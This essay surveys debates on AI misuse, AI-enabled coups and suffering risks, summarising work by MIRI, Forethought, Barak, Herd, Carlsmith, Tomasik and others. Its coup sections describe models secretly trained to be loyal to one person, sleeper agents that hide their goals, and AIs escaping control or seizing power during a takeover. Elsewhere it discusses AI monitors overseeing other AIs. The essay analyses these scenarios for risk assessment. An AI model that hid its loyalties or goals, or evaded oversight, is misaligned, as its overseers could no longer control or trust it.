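Pessimists who expect superintelligence soon can reply that people won't have long to do harm with weaker AI. The strength of this reply depends on when superintelligence arrives, which MIRI doesn't claim to know. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills ten million people is 2% a year (another invented figure). The chance of at least one such attack is then about 4% over two years and about 33% over twenty.

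Even in the short version, the average toll is 400,000 lives over two years. A pessimist could reasonably judge that other work would save more people, but it would be strange to call the loss small. A constant 2% is also too simple, because AI would grow more capable throughout the period. Most of the danger might come near the end, when the best models would be far more useful to attackers than those of 2026.

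The pessimists' own plans create a further problem for this reply. If governments halted AI development before anyone built a superintelligence, people would have useful, mostly obedient AI for a long time. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last for decades while researchers learned how to proceed safely. Pessimists can argue that this period will be short because superintelligence will kill everyone, but if their plans to prevent that succeed, the misuse of weaker AI will be a problem for a generation.

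### Would stopping AI development limit misuse?

The pessimists' last reply is that a halt would also protect people from misuse. A global halt in 2026 would stop companies from building models that crossed the CB-2 threshold, and so would prevent much of the harm that Anthropic's tests are meant to anticipate. The halt Barnett and Scher propose would be even more effective, because it would cover the deployment of frontier AI as well as its development.

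A halt would do more to prevent new dangers than to remove existing ones. Anthropic considers its current models capable enough to help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Governments could order companies to withdraw such models, but they couldn't recall an open-weight model from everyone who had downloaded it.

Training a model to a given level of capability also gets cheaper over time. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. As an illustration, if costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. A halt aimed only at the largest projects would then leave dangerous models within reach of many more people. To keep misuse low,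 the halt would have to restrict smaller and smaller projects or slow the research that makes training cheaper.

People who worry mainly about misuse also have less drastic options, which don't require anyone to stop building stronger AI. 80,000 Hours argues that safeguards only need to keep pace with capabilities. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, companies can restrict their riskiest models to customers they have checked, and governments can license developers.

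By Barnett and Scher's own ratings, there are several ways to reduce misuse. They compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and rate misuse as a high risk only in the one most like the present, where companies develop AI with little regulation. They rate it as a low risk under a halt, a project run by the US government, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. Their case for a halt rests mostly on loss of control, which they rate as a low risk under a halt but not under the other two.

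### MIRI's advice on misuse

Pessimists also consider the harm that weaker AI could do. Barnett and Scher expect that on the present course companies will openly release highly capable models, and warn that this would drastically increase the risk from malicious actors, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. MIRI's Technical Governance Team lists reducing harm from misuse and proliferation among the aims of its security work.

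In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the government's standards agency NIST, drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful AI models (NIST AI 800-1). In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI welcomed the draft, especially its advice on preventing the theft of models. MIRI also looked forward to guidance on accidents and misalignment, and noted that malicious people might worsen those risks by using powerful models carelessly or by speeding up unsafe AI development.

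MIRI mainly criticized the draft for sounding too confident about what tests could establish. A model may fail an easy test because the testers didn't know how to bring out an ability it has. Companies might then release it with a false sense of security. The later trial with 153 novices shows how serious the difficulty is, since eight weeks of careful work could not rule out either that AI had hindered the participants or that it had more than doubled their success.

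MIRI suggested that companies commit to firm limits, or "red lines", at which they would halt development or restrict use, and that independent experts scrutinise those limits. For example, it proposed that a company should not deploy a model in a way that carried more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing over 1,000 people. It admitted that nobody had a good way to tell whether a model exceeded such a limit, so it recommended that developers make a positive case for safety for the most severe risks and have independent experts assess that case.

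MIRI also wanted companies to offer powerful models through a controlled service instead of publishing them, so that they could withdraw a model that proved more capable than expected. It feared that companies would learn to satisfy misuse limits with unprincipled arguments, then use the same arguments about misalignment, where MIRI considered them even less valid.

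## Could a small group take power with AI it still controls?

Humanity would probably recover from most attacks that people could carry out with obedient AI, but it might not recover from a government that used such AI to make itself impossible to remove.

A small group might not need a superintelligence to take over a country, so the pessimists' argument that no one could control a superintelligence doesn't rule out this danger. To dismiss it, they need to show that such a regime couldn't last.

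### How obedient AI could remove the checks on a ruler

AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup normally needs. In a Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but fear of rivals could lead a country to deploy them before it has good safeguards. A head of state could then press for the weapons to follow the leader's orders even when those orders are illegal.

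A ruler might not need robot soldiers. AI staff in the civil service could watch, censor and harass opponents, and a general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. Eventually the ruler could use AI to replace even the people who helped with the coup.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines a data centre full of AI tax inspectors. If the government told the inspectors to go after its political opponents, they would not leak the order, blow the whistle or resign. Auditing a journalist's tax returns every year requires little strategic skill, so this kind of repression is possible with AI far short of superintelligence.

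A plotter could also hide whom an AI serves. Forethought describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company, having replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems, orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to one person. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and the army would eventually buy some of them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Government inspectors might miss such a loyalty if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs.

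Pessimists fairly object that making a hidden loyalty survive several generations of ever more capable models would require the plotter to solve much of the inner alignment problem, which they think nobody can do. But the loyalty might need to survive only one or two generations and work only on the day of the takeover.

A few people could also keep the strongest models for themselves, perhaps by claiming that security required it. Their AI could design weapons without human engineers who might expose the plan, or hack into robots the army already owned. The group might not need most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

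Forethought combines these dangers in a fictional story about Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The military buys drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He may well believe throughout that he is preventing something worse.

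### Would the AI refuse to help?

Some developers hope that a well-designed AI would refuse to take part. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for instance, tells them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Barak shares the intention but expects this defence to fail. An AI in a classified facility can't go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, so it may not know that its small task is part of a coup. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules. Barak wouldn't want an AI to be free to leak state secrets whenever it judged that a government was acting wrongly, even though he thinks Edward Snowden's leaks were good for American civil liberties.

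Barak would rather use AI to watch the government. Officials can let an AI monitor read secret files and then erase its memory, which they can't do with a human inspector, and nobody can hide wrongdoing from it by burying the evidence in paperwork. He wants government oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models. This would make a coup harder to prepare in secret, though it wouldn't help much once the plotters had robots in the streets.

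Forethought also favours oversight, along with audits for hidden loyalties and technical limits on what even a company's leaders can ask its models to do. A leader who is gaining power could remove many of these safeguards, but no one person could remove all of them. Leaders who don't yet know which of them would end up in power also have a selfish reason to support the safeguards.

### Would the most ruthless owner strike first?

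Seth Herd, who works on alignment, is fairly optimistic that engineers can make AI follow orders, but the prospect frightens him. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* he expects the first AGIs to be obedient, partly because people who run AI projects like power and partly because he thinks obedience is easier to engineer than good values. Unless somebody uses an early AGI to stop others from building their own, he expects more and more people to have one that can improve itself.

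Sooner or later, one owner tells an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, become more intelligent and invent weapons until it can take over. Herd thinks the first owner to try this would probably win. He compares the situation to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if nobody attacked.

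Herd fears that the worst of the owners would attack first and control the future, because decent people hesitate to risk mass death.

The danger grows with the number of owners, just as the danger of deliberate release grows with the number of people with access to an AI. Herd thinks a few governments could keep the peace for a while, as the nine nuclear powers have so far, but not indefinitely.

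One commenter thought Herd's argument contradicted itself, because if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group could use the same capabilities to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Herd agreed that it could, but feared that such a group would put off a dangerous and possibly bloody step until someone worse had acted. After more discussion, he decided that the first groups with AGI probably would try to stop the others, even at considerable risk.

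His comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma may also be too bleak. An owner who expects a long and comfortable life in a peaceful world gains little by risking everything to rule it. If most owners are like that, they would attack only if they feared someone else was about to, and inspections and treaties can reduce such fears. This is less reassuring if even one owner wants to rule the world whatever the others do.

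Pessimists would object to a much earlier step in Herd's scenario, where an owner tells an AI to go into hiding and make itself vastly more intelligent. The owner has no way to check whether the AI that returns is still obedient. The scenario therefore requires the AI to stay obedient through a long period of unsupervised self-improvement, which is about the hardest test of alignment anyone could devise.

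### Is the power itself the danger?

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks people argue too much about whether humans or machines will be in control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from the power superintelligence confers, whoever uses it. He builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, the idea that there may be some cheap, easily made technology that could end civilisation. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them, and several who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up. Within a few years, a superintelligence might find other such "recipes for ruin" that humans would have taken centuries to find, or never found at all.

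Nielsen doubts that alignment could keep such recipes out of the wrong hands. Companies can train a model to refuse, but armies, open-source groups and hostile states will want models with fewer restrictions and can adapt the same training methods to build them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

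Nielsen also argues that alignment work brings the danger closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, and that success helped set off the race to build stronger AI. Nielsen fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

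This part of his argument is hard to test. Without Christiano's work, companies might have taken another year to find a different way to make chatbots pleasant, or investors might have lost interest.

Nielsen objects when people describe his view as a worry about misuse. He complains that people confuse controlling a superintelligence with being safe from it, though he doesn't deny that an AI could escape control. He expects that if alignment succeeds, either one organisation will use its superintelligence to establish totalitarian rule or several will build their own and come into conflict. Avoiding both would take far better government than any country has today.

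Pessimists can accept much of this, including the charge that commercial alignment work speeds up AI. They would not accept that control is secondary. If nobody can control a superintelligence, governing its owners better helps only if it stops them from building one. Someone more hopeful about alignment could reply that a superintelligence with good values would keep the recipes for ruin to itself. But Nielsen's point about armies applies here too, because armies would want a superintelligence that didn't withhold them.

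### Buterin's fear of central power

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8% or 9%. But he also warned that putting all the power into one organisation to prevent this would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape".

He also explained how a small lead could turn into total dominance. If every AI project grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays constant, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. Suppose a project's capability x grows according to dx/dt = x², so that doubling its capability doubles its percentage growth rate. One project starts at 1.0 and another at 1.1. By time 0.9, the first has reached 10 and the second 110, so a 10% lead has become eleven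 to one. Nobody knows whether AI will follow such a curve, and in practice shortages of chips and electricity would eventually flatten it.

The interview changed Herd's mind. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, he writes that he used to dismiss fears of centralized power because he assumed humans wouldn't control a superintelligence and, as a Westerner, thought central power was fairly safe. He now expects governments to take over the important decisions at AI companies before anyone reaches superintelligence. He adds that even if a democracy ends up in charge, it "only needs to fail once" for an emperor to rule forever.

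In 2025 Buterin applied his view to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one ending, a misaligned AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. He would expect a world with such advanced AI to have better air filters, quick detection of new viruses, much more secure software, and personal AI assistants that protect their owners from manipulation. He wants capabilities to stay widely spread because nobody else would have the means to resist a single dominant AI if it turned out to be misaligned. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports that in December 2025 he still considered protection against concentrated power a key to safe progress.

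Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Kokotajlo pointed out that in the ending Buterin criticised, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people have no loyal assistants to protect them. The researcher Abram Demski added that the defensive technology would itself come from AIs, and that the best of them would be working together against humanity. Davidson was more hopeful, arguing that if building weapons and factories takes years, an aligned AI six months behind the leader might still arrive in time to help.

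Buterin's plan therefore depends on someone having an aligned AI reasonably close to the frontier. It makes most sense to people who, like him, think alignment has a good chance of succeeding somewhere. Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic, but he shares Buterin's worry about building one dominant AI and would prefer international coordination.

### Would a dictator lose control of the AI?

A pessimist would expect a dictatorship that took power with AI to be brief. The dictator would have rivals abroad and probably within the regime, and the obvious way to stay ahead of them would be to build a stronger AI. With nobody left to object, the regime would keep training stronger models until it had a superintelligence, which would have no more reason to serve the dictator than to serve anyone else.

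Attempting a coup might make the plotters lose control of their AI sooner. One participant in the discussion of Forethought's report pointed out that plotters can't use many people to monitor their AI, because most people would oppose the plot. An AI with its own goals could take power during the coup, or let the human leader appear to rule as long as that served its goals.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models has a 20% chance of escaping the dictator's control. A dictator who built ten generations would have about an 11% chance of keeping control, while one who stopped after two would have a 64% chance.

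So the pessimists' answer assumes that a dictator would keep building more capable AI, but one who knew their arguments might stop. AI could watch citizens, read their messages and patrol streets without being brilliant, as long as it was reliable. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people, and a ruler whose AI could do their work would have little domestic reason to build anything cleverer. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s with far weaker technology, and the country's nuclear weapons help to deter an invasion.

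A ruler who wanted to control the whole world would find it harder to stop short of superintelligence. Forethought suggests that the best route to world domination might begin with a coup in the country that leads in AI. But conquering other nuclear powers, or permanently preventing them from building a superintelligence, might take something close to a superintelligence. The pessimists' answer is therefore a much better response to worries about a permanent world government than to worries about decades of tyranny in one country.

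A tyrant who stopped developing stronger AI would still die with everyone else if another country built a superintelligence. National tyranny would therefore last only if superintelligence came late or governments prevented it. If it came soon, plotters would have to act after AI became strong enough to seize a country but before it became too strong to control. The coups Forethought describes mostly involve AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking. Such an AI might soon help build a superintelligence, leaving plotters perhaps a few months.

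Barak gives a reason to think the dictator might keep control even without stopping. He describes the misalignment of today's models as "bounded", meaning that they do a task badly or go too far in pursuing it, but don't secretly pursue some unrelated goal. People can therefore still use one AI to monitor another. He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as AIs help to build their successors, and he thinks enough investment could make it shrink. Pessimists expect it to grow. Dictators are also bad at hearing that a favourite project is going wrong, which would make it harder to keep control.

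### Should a pessimist welcome a coup?

Forethought argues that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, preventing coups would deserve much more effort than it gets now, because so few people work on it. One reader concluded from the same comparison that a coup that ended the race to build AI might prevent an AI takeover, and so be the best thing that could happen to humanity.

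Suppose a human coup loses 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover loses all of it, and avoiding both loses nothing. Let q be the chance that AI would have taken over if the coup hadn't happened. The future is then worth 1 − q on average without the coup and 0.9 with it, so the coup is an improvement whenever q is above 10%. Pessimists put the general risk of an AI takeover far above that.

Another participant replied that q would probably be much lower than the general risk. In a successful human coup, AI systems gain control of a country and then hand it to the person who gave the orders. This would happen mainly where alignment was going well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. Where alignment was going badly, the attempted coup would probably end in an AI takeover. Pessimists therefore have good reason not to welcome a plot, since by their own estimates most plots would end that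 way.

The participants also disagreed about how much protection a successful coup would bring. It would end the race inside one country, but other countries might keep racing. The tenth was only a number chosen for the sake of argument; the report's presentation says one person ruling the world might even be worse than an AI takeover.

### If value is fragile, could human rulers ruin the future too?

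Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so a future shaped by slightly wrong goals would contain almost nothing of worth. An AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. This can happen because two standards that agree in ordinary cases can diverge in extreme ones. Exam results, for example, track learning fairly well until a school devotes all its effort to raising them. A superintelligence would search an enormous range of possible futures for the one that scored best by its own standard, and by our standard that future might be no better than one chosen at random.

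The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks why this argument should apply only to AI. Some of his friends would happily repeat the best experience for ever, or live in a machine simulating a perfect life. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, mostly agree in daily life. But with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. Soares expects early AI minds to be messy bundles of drives that could settle in many different ways as they reflect on themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is true of people too.

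Taken to its limit, the pessimists' reasoning implies that you can't trust anyone else with the universe, or even yourself a year from now, because experiences like reading books or falling in love might have changed your values. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, but he thinks their premises lead toward it.

If value is so fragile that small errors in an AI's goals would ruin the future, an AI that perfectly obeyed the wrong person might waste the future almost as thoroughly as one that obeyed nobody. Pessimists who treat the choice of ruler as a minor matter therefore have to explain why those small errors would be so much worse than the differences between people.

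Pessimists about alignment often reply that people who argue about who should rule are fighting over a "poisoned banana". Carlsmith accepts that people should set such quarrels aside when they face a common danger. But this is a reason to postpone the question of who should rule, and it doesn't explain why a human ruler's values would be good enough.

Another possible reply is that most people would want much the same things if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith finds this convenient and so far undefended.

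Pessimists have a stronger argument if they separate extinction from the loss of an ideal future. Nearly every human ruler would want some people around, so humans would survive, whereas an AI with more or less arbitrary goals would have no such wish. People also have similar bodies and brains and share much of their upbringing, so their values are probably much closer to one another's than to an AI's. Carlsmith himself thinks a great many people would do much better with the universe than an AI that turned it into paperclips.

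A selfish ruler might also leave a good deal for others. If one person controlled, say, a hundred billion galaxies and gave away a thousandth of them, everybody else would have a hundred million. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, Herd suspects that only a strongly sociopathic and sadistic dictator would never share such wealth, but Herd would hate to gamble on it. But a ruler who wanted others to suffer could make survival worse than extinction.

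This reply saves the pessimists' forecast of extinction, but they have to give up the strongest version of fragile value.

Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining any single mind, human or artificial, with complete power. People with different values live together partly because none of them can impose those values on everyone else. He would therefore treat alignment less as a search for perfect values and more as a problem of balancing power. A balance among AIs that cared nothing for humans would do little to protect us, though, because they could bargain peacefully with one another and leave us out.

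## Could partial success be worse than extinction?

Alignment pessimists usually rank dangers by how likely they are to kill everyone. That ranking works only if nothing is worse than everyone dying. A ruler who enjoyed other people's pain could use an obedient superintelligence to keep them alive and suffering indefinitely. An AI that had learned most of what people value might fill galaxies with miserable minds by mistake. If such futures are bad enough, a small chance of one could matter more than a large chance of extinction.

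Researchers call these dangers s-risks, risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that people with very different values have reason to prevent them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of a large project from suffering that somebody causes deliberately.

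Pessimists have also considered outcomes worse than extinction. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) calls any AI outcome "hyperexistential" if it is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

Even careful rankings can omit outcomes worse than extinction. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin uses his intuition to score each misuse scenario from 1 to 10 for likelihood and severity. He judges a permanent, expanding totalitarian state to be fairly implausible but moderately to highly severe. However, his severity scale stops at 10, which means certain existential catastrophe, so a dictatorship far worse than extinction could score no higher than extinction.

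### An invented example

Suppose that building a superintelligence has a 95% chance of causing extinction, a 4% chance of leading to a good future and a 1% chance of leading to a terrible one full of suffering. Value extinction at 0, the good future at 1 and the terrible future at −k. The expected value is then:

0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × (−k) = 0.04 − 0.01k

This turns negative once k exceeds 4. Someone who thinks the terrible future is more than four times as bad as the good one is good should therefore consider this gamble worse than certain extinction. (That is no argument for extinction, because people could also decline to build the AI.)

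The chance of extinction doesn't affect where the value turns negative. With a 50% chance of extinction, 40% of a good future and 10% of a terrible one, the threshold for k is still 4. So a pessimist can't dismiss terrible futures just because extinction is far more likely.

The 95% does matter for deciding what to work on. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to a good future gains 0.01, while moving one from the terrible future to extinction gains 0.01k. If k is 10, each point of the terrible future deserves ten times as much effort as a point of extinction, but there is only one such point, compared with 95 of extinction. Someone who could either replace all the extinction with good futures or replace all the terrible futures with extinction should choose to prevent extinction unless k is above 95.

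This reasoning makes the moral assumptions that a life can be worse than not existing, and that one person's suffering can be weighed against another's happiness on a single scale. Someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight, and thinks an AI could produce as much happiness as suffering, would set k at about 1 and find the gamble worthwhile. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would value the good future at no more than 0, so any chance of the terrible future would make the total negative.

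Valuing extinction at 0 also ignores the harm of killing everyone now alive. If that harm counts as a loss of d, the gamble is worse than certain extinction only when k exceeds 4 + 5d, which is 9 if d is 1. Some people also reject expected value for cases like this, because anyone using it could win an argument by imagining a future with a large enough k.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that caring only about existential risk would make sense if every likely future were either extremely good or close to worthless. A future valued at −k fits neither description.

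### An AI that gets one value wrong

Brian Tomasik, who writes about s-risks on the website Reducing Suffering, calls an AI a "near miss" if its makers got alignment slightly wrong in a way that may be disastrous. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to create minds for their own sake. An AI with goals closer to human ones is more likely to create beings that people would sympathise with, and a mistake could make those beings' lives awful.

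In his simplest example, engineers give an AI a perfect description of human values, V, and tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then flips the sign in its memory, so the AI maximises −V and produces the worst future it can. Engineers could prevent this accident with error-correcting memory, but people make sign errors too. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign was asked about a suspicious email to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta, and replied that it was "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

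Tomasik considers another example slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This would cause much less suffering than a sign flip, since the AI isn't trying to cause suffering, but the suffering could still extend across the cosmos.

Tomasik thinks near misses are a special problem for people who want an AI to minimise suffering. Suppose the future would by default contain only a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that minimised suffering could remove at most that millionth, while one whose goal was reversed would create the maximum. A chance of reversal above one in a million would outweigh the benefit. He calls this calculation simplistic and hasn't decided whether the conclusion is right.

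Yudkowsky similarly argues that the design of an AI that maximises V is a single error away from the design of one that maximises −V. Extortion is another danger, because someone who wanted something from an AI that cared about V could threaten to bring about whatever V ranks lowest. An enemy who knew V in full would know which threat would work best.

One apparent fix is to make the AI hate something harmless above all else, such as a piece of paper with a particular code written on it. If the sign of its goals flipped, it would then fill the universe with that paper without tormenting anyone. Yudkowsky expects this to fail. The AI would realise that the paper was a danger only because the AI hated it, and would leave that hatred out when it designed its successor.

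He would rather build an early AI that does limited tasks, avoids side effects its operators haven't approved and never contains a full description of human values. People training it could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Flipping the sign of its goal might then produce an AI that killed everyone, but the AI wouldn't have the information to find something worse.

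This fits Yudkowsky's low standard for success, which requires only an AI that can complete one big task without killing most people. But his advice is hard to follow with today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including detailed accounts of what people dread most. A model can know these things without aiming for them, so any safe distance would have to be in its goals, which engineers can't yet reliably determine.

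Near misses may not be worse overall than complete failures. Tomasik points out that a paperclip-maximising AI would be willing to simulate people and animals in agony if the computations were useful, whereas a nearly aligned AI might have learned to avoid torture. A nearly aligned AI might also misunderstand what makes a being sentient and create very few sentient beings. If he is right about the paperclip maximiser, some futures in which humanity dies out should be valued below 0.

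### A cruel person with an obedient AI

A cruel person could cause suffering on the same scale without any engineering mistake. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating people for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. When the men who plotted to kill Hitler in 1944 were hanged, he had the hanging filmed, and his minister Albert Speer said that Hitler had the film shown again and again.

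People with such traits often crave power, and Althaus and Baumann think they may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an aligned AGI and the ability to upload his mind to a computer, which would make him immortal. Whether such a person gained control by a coup or an election, nobody would be left to restrain him. Past tyrants have all died, and their deaths often ended the worst of the cruelty.

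Malevolent leaders also tend to take more risks, so one in charge of an AI project might ignore signs that the AI was misaligned. Pessimists would expect such a project to usually end with the AI killing everyone, including the leader.

The historical evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that extremist ideologies or political instability may explain more of that harm than personality does. They also name rulers who used autocratic power comparatively well, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev.

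Yudkowsky's advice about near misses wouldn't help much here, because even if an AI had never learned what people dread, a cruel owner could describe to it the suffering they wanted.

### Are the tools too crude to build a hell?

In *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (2022), Thane Ruthenis gives pessimists a reason to think that neither danger is close. (An exfohazard is information that does harm if too many people know it.) He treats alignment as putting human preferences into an AI bit by bit, where each bit halves the range of goals the AI might have. He thinks a perfect world would take many thousands of bits and current training sets almost none, so an AI's preferences would be more or less random and it would kill us quickly.

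He thinks a hell would take about as many bits to specify as a perfect world, because it is a perfect world with the sign flipped. Engineers who could build a hell could therefore almost certainly build a utopia. He concludes that an accidental hell is possible only within a very narrow range of technical ability.

An invented example with far fewer bits makes this easier to check. Suppose 19 bits describe what people care about, and a twentieth, the sign, determines whether the AI promotes those things or opposes them. Engineers set the sign last, and chance decides any bits they haven't set. If the first 19 bits are all correct, the result is utopia or hell, depending on the sign. Every other combination means extinction.

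| Bits set correctly | Chance of utopia | Chance of hell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 15 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 |
| 19 (all but the sign) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | certain | none |

Ruthenis is right that hell is extremely unlikely when few bits are set. But each further bit that researchers set doubles the chance of hell, until only the sign is left to set. Tomasik describes a similar curve, in which the risk of a near miss starts at about zero with no alignment research, rises to a peak, and falls to zero with perfect alignment. If pessimists are right that researchers have barely started on alignment, more progress will make near misses more likely for some time.

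Progress also makes utopia more likely, but until the engineers set the sign, the two chances in the table are equal. The gamble therefore has a negative value for anyone who sets k above 1.

The chance of an accidental hell depends heavily on when engineers set the sign. If they set it first and protected it, that chance would be zero in every row of the table except the first, where they haven't set any bits. The sign may also be easier to check than the other bits, since testers would probably notice if a weak AI did the opposite of what they wanted, unless it was hiding its goals.

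It's also doubtful that hell is as hard to build as utopia. A future can be worse than extinction without being the worst one possible. If human value is as fragile as Yudkowsky has argued, a utopia has to get nearly everything right, whereas a terrible future needs only minds that can suffer and something that makes them suffer. If, for example, it took 12 bits to specify a terrible future and 20 to specify a utopia, an AI with random goals would be 256 times as likely to produce the terrible future.

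Yudkowsky calls a hyperexistential catastrophe "a much smaller target" than ordinary extinction, since most simple goals would lead an AI merely to kill us. Terrible futures could still outnumber good ones, even if they are much rarer than extinction. In the expected-value example, the ratio of good to terrible futures determines whether k has to be large.

Once engineers can specify an AI's goals exactly, the outcome depends on who gives the orders rather than on accidents, because the tools that can give an AI the goal of building a utopia can also give it any other goal. In *Accurate Models*, Ruthenis argues that most people's preferences aren't safe to impose on the whole future, and that solving alignment and then giving the AI the wrong goals would be much worse than extinction.

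The pessimists' argument against this worry therefore gets weaker as alignment research succeeds. If better methods raised the chance that somebody controls a superintelligence from 5% to 60% (invented figures again), a torturer would be twelve times as likely to end up in control.

In the comments on *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, one reader objects that an AI trained on human writing might turn out decent by default and be hard to point at arbitrary goals, so a cruel owner would struggle to misuse it. Ruthenis replies that even the essay that introduced alignment by default gave it only about a 10% chance.

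### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He first compares average humans with average AIs. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers try to reward AI for being helpful and honest, and can watch its behaviour much more closely than anyone can watch a person's. He considers today's AI systems kinder and more patient than most people.

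But average people and average AIs don't seize power. An AI takeover would mean that alignment had at least partly failed. Nobody knows much about the values of future AI, so the AIs that took over might have far worse values than average. Davidson thinks this counts only moderately against AI. Whether an AI takes over depends mostly on whether it accepts human correction, and training might fail to teach it to accept correction while still giving it fairly good values.

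The people most willing to seize control of the world are also likely to be worse than average. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to act from sadism or revenge and to mishandle threats or dangerous technologies, though a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid such mishandling.

He also sees weaknesses in his own case. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success rather than kindness. AIs trained mostly this way might use the future for something with hardly any human value.

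Alignment pessimists reject the starting point of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. In a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, one participant repeats the point that good behaviour in training is little evidence of an AI's goals. On this view, if alignment is hard, an AI that takes over will have more or less random goals, and everyone will die. The participant also thinks that goals exactly opposite to ours are about as likely as aligned ones, and that both are very unlikely.

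Such a pessimist must then ask whether being ruled by a human would be better than extinction. One reason to think so is that even bad people often do harm for practical reasons. Slave owners wanted labour, and many dictators killed rivals because they feared being killed. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would need nobody's labour and have no rivals to fear. Davidson accepts that such a ruler might behave better once in power.

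Others in the LessWrong discussion give further reasons for optimism. Most of what people want, even to be admired or feared, requires other people to exist. Few dictators would care much about distant galaxies, so life there might be good even if it was terrible close to them. If people survived, they would also have some chance of a better ruler later.

Their critics reply that a dictator could replace human company with AIs made to be funnier or more attractive. A dictator who wanted to live as long as possible might also seize the distant galaxies for their energy. Removing the practical reasons for cruelty does not remove sadism either, since Hitler gained no obvious practical advantage from watching that film over and over.

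Even if most rulers would be tolerable, the exceptions could outweigh them. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0. If 19 out of 20 possible rulers would produce a future worth 0.5 and the twentieth would produce one worth −k, the average is 0.475 − 0.05k, which is worse than extinction if k exceeds 9.5. If only one ruler in a hundred were that bad, k would have to exceed 49.5.

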